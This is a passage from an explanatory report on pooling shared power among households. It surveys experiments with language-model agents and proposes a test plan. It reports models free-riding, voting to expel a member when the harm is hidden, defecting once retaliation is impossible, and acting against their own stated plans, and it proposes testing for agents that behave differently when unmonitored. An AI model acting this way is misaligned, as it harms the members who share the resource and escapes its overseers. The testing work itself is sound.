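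The pool's norm consists mostly of duties, and one of the pool's members can never be seen fulfilling the main duty. The households should therefore give newcomers the written norm rather than expecting them to infer it from members' conduct. Inference is more useful to the manager, who can compare the norm that members' conduct suggests with the one they adopted.

### Language models that share a resource

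Developers can give a language model the written norm as text. They can also train the model on stated principles or on people's rankings of its answers. Tennant and colleagues mention a suggestion that such training may only put a "safety wrapper" around an unaltered model, and that later training could easily remove the wrapper.

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models harvest a shared resource such as a lake of fish. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, the stock left after each round's catch doubles, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 units remain. Five agents can take 10 units each indefinitely. If each takes 11, the next three rounds start with 90, 70 and 30 units, and the fourth catch empties the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models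 in the original study kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term effects.

GovSim can also give each agent a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as that agent is about to take. A similar hint for the pool could describe what would happen if everyone contributed as much as the agent. C should pay attention to this hint, but D would learn only that the pool would be empty. The hint should instead describe what would happen if everyone with the same capacity contributed as much as the agent.

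Rehm's September 2026 study used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version where each of five agents needs 7 units a round. Even when the lake could feed all five, every agent survived the 12 rounds in only 21 of 40 runs. When the agents could pass laws, all survived in 30 of 40 runs, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could sustain a catch of only 28 units and the agents needed 35, only one of 40 groups succeeded, even with laws.

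Two changes each raised that figure to 11 in 40. When the models could reason at greater length, every successful group got there by reducing its membership. When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The two changes produced the same success rate but opposite outcomes for a household like D.

Members' votes were also weak protection. Rehm repeatedly put one expulsion law to the vote. It won 8% of votes when a preview named the agent it would immediately remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap. A pool that lets its agents amend the norm should therefore list who would lose under each proposal, including in later rounds.

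### Free riding and reciprocity in language models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models between January and March 2025 in a game where seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, and agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. Agents running on o1-preview did so in 51% of cases, though that figure comes from a single run. The four models without such training, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, never contributed that little.

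The claim in the paper's subtitle, that reasoning models become free riders, is too broad. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, never free rode at its medium setting. Affonso reported in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time with or without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with extended reasoning and 28.5% without it.

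Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including the repeated game between B and E with the same payoffs. An earlier study of repeated games by Elif Akata and colleagues, published in 2025, had found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single refusal. Affonso followed their way of wording the prompts, which gives the options neutral letters instead of names like "cooperate". The newer models varied widely in how they responded to a partner's last move:

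| Model | Cooperated after the partner cooperated | Cooperated after the partner refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Even the most cooperative of these models forgave far less often than the one-third rate that is safe with these payoffs. At a forgiveness rate of 4.5%, a single mistake would lead to about 21 further refusals on average, compared with two at the one-third rate. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the tenth and last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. This difference would matter whenever a household is about to leave the pool.

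In Affonso's tests, overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These two rates are not fully comparable, because GPT-5 Nano also played against other models, while Claude Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination. Rates also changed greatly between model generations, rising from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's Flash models and falling from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's small models. Developers have since released newer models, so the main lesson for a household is that a software update may change how its agent treats the neighbours.

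Details that should not matter can also change a model's behaviour. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models. Swapping the order of the two available actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But changes to presentation alone shifted behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content of the instructions, such as a moral framing.

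A high contribution does not prove that an agent is following a norm. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' contributions to a public good stayed the same even when the good returned nothing, and others in which models had a correct plan but acted against it.

These experiments also leave out the hardest case for the pool, a member that cannot contribute, so their results do not predict how a model would treat D. GovSim gives all its agents the same role and rights, every agent in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game has 20 tokens to contribute, and Rehm's agents all start out able to fish.

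### A test plan for the pool

The first test, which needs no agents, is a program that lists every combination of capacity (none or some), delivery (nothing, part or all) and excuse (yes or no), and checks that the norm gives exactly one answer for each possible case. Suppose the norm states that a member delivering its full capacity gets a share, and that a member delivering nothing gets none unless the manager has excused it. D has no capacity, so it delivers its full capacity by delivering nothing. Before D has its certificate, both rules therefore apply to it and contradict each other. If E delivers 15 of its 20 units, neither rule applies.

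Consistent rules can still produce a bad result. The Journal of Applied Logics survey therefore separates checking that norms are consistent from verifying that enforcing them gives the system a desired property. For example, the households might require that no excused member ever goes two rounds in a row without power. If B's excuse lasts ten rounds and the manager takes two more to renew it, a model checker would find a run in which B gets no power in rounds 11 and 12.

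The second test uses cases with known answers. Under the needs-first rule, with shares in proportion to need when the pool is short, the software should reproduce these figures:

| Case | Pool | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 120 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| B's panels fail and the manager excuses B | 84 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 28 | 14 |
| The manager wrongly excuses C | 120 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 32 | 16 |
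| C contributes 30 units | 156 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

The last row leaves 6 units over, and the norm needs a rule for them. If the manager divides them equally, C ends with 31.2 units if it contributes and 30 if it holds back.

The remaining tests add difficult members and follow each one for many rounds. A cheat is best compared with an honest twin, a household with the same panels and needs that keeps the norm. Suppose C lies about having no capacity and the manager believes it for five rounds. C has 54 units a round, 22.8 more than its twin, and gains 114 in all. If C then only loses its share, it falls behind its twin by 1.2 units a round and takes 95 rounds to lose what it gained. If it must also return the 24 units it drew each round, it gives back 120 and ends 6 behind. During the five rounds, the lie leaves D 8 units a round short of its need, so the test should record D's loss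 as well as C's gain.

| Test | Sign of a pass | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions and gaps | One answer for every possible case | Two opposite answers, or none |
| Known answers | The right shares, even if households swap names or places in the list | A share that depends on a name or position |
| Free rider | It ends with less than its honest twin | It ends ahead, or other agents begin to copy it |
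| Liar about ability | It ends behind its twin, and the members it harmed recover their losses | It keeps a profit after discovery |
| Newcomer | An honest one recovers its dues by an agreed round; a returning cheat gains nothing | A household without capacity can never join, or each new name brings a profit |
| Dependant | It receives its minimum in every round, including during an appeal | Any round below the minimum, or expulsion |
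| Wording and order | The same decision when the instructions list the options differently | Contributions change although the rules have not |
| Temptation | Members still contribute when holding back pays slightly more | They contribute only while it is profitable |

For the temptation test, the households can lower the gain from pooling to 15%, so that C profits slightly more from holding back, even with the sanction. A separate run in which agents know nobody is monitoring them would show whether they depend on the supervisor.

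Averages can hide the most important failures. If D gets nothing for three rounds during an appeal and 40 units in each of the next seven, it averages 28 units a round, more than an equal share of 24, but its residents have gone three rounds without heating. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's measures as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. None of these shows who gets less, so the test report needs a separate line for each household, with its total and the least it received in any round.

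Expulsion can even raise a group's average. By Rehm's main measure, a group succeeds if nobody starves, even if it has expelled somebody, though he tracks removals separately. Under the needs-first rule, A, B, D and E receive an average of 30 units each. If they expelled D and shared out its 40 units, the remaining three would average 40. The households should still count every original member, so that the average stays at 30 and the minimum is zero.

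Agents that learn or use language models may behave differently each time, so one run without a violation is weak evidence that they follow the norm. If a fault leaves D without power in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten runs. It takes 59 runs to reduce that chance below 5%, and testing has to start again whenever a household installs a new model.
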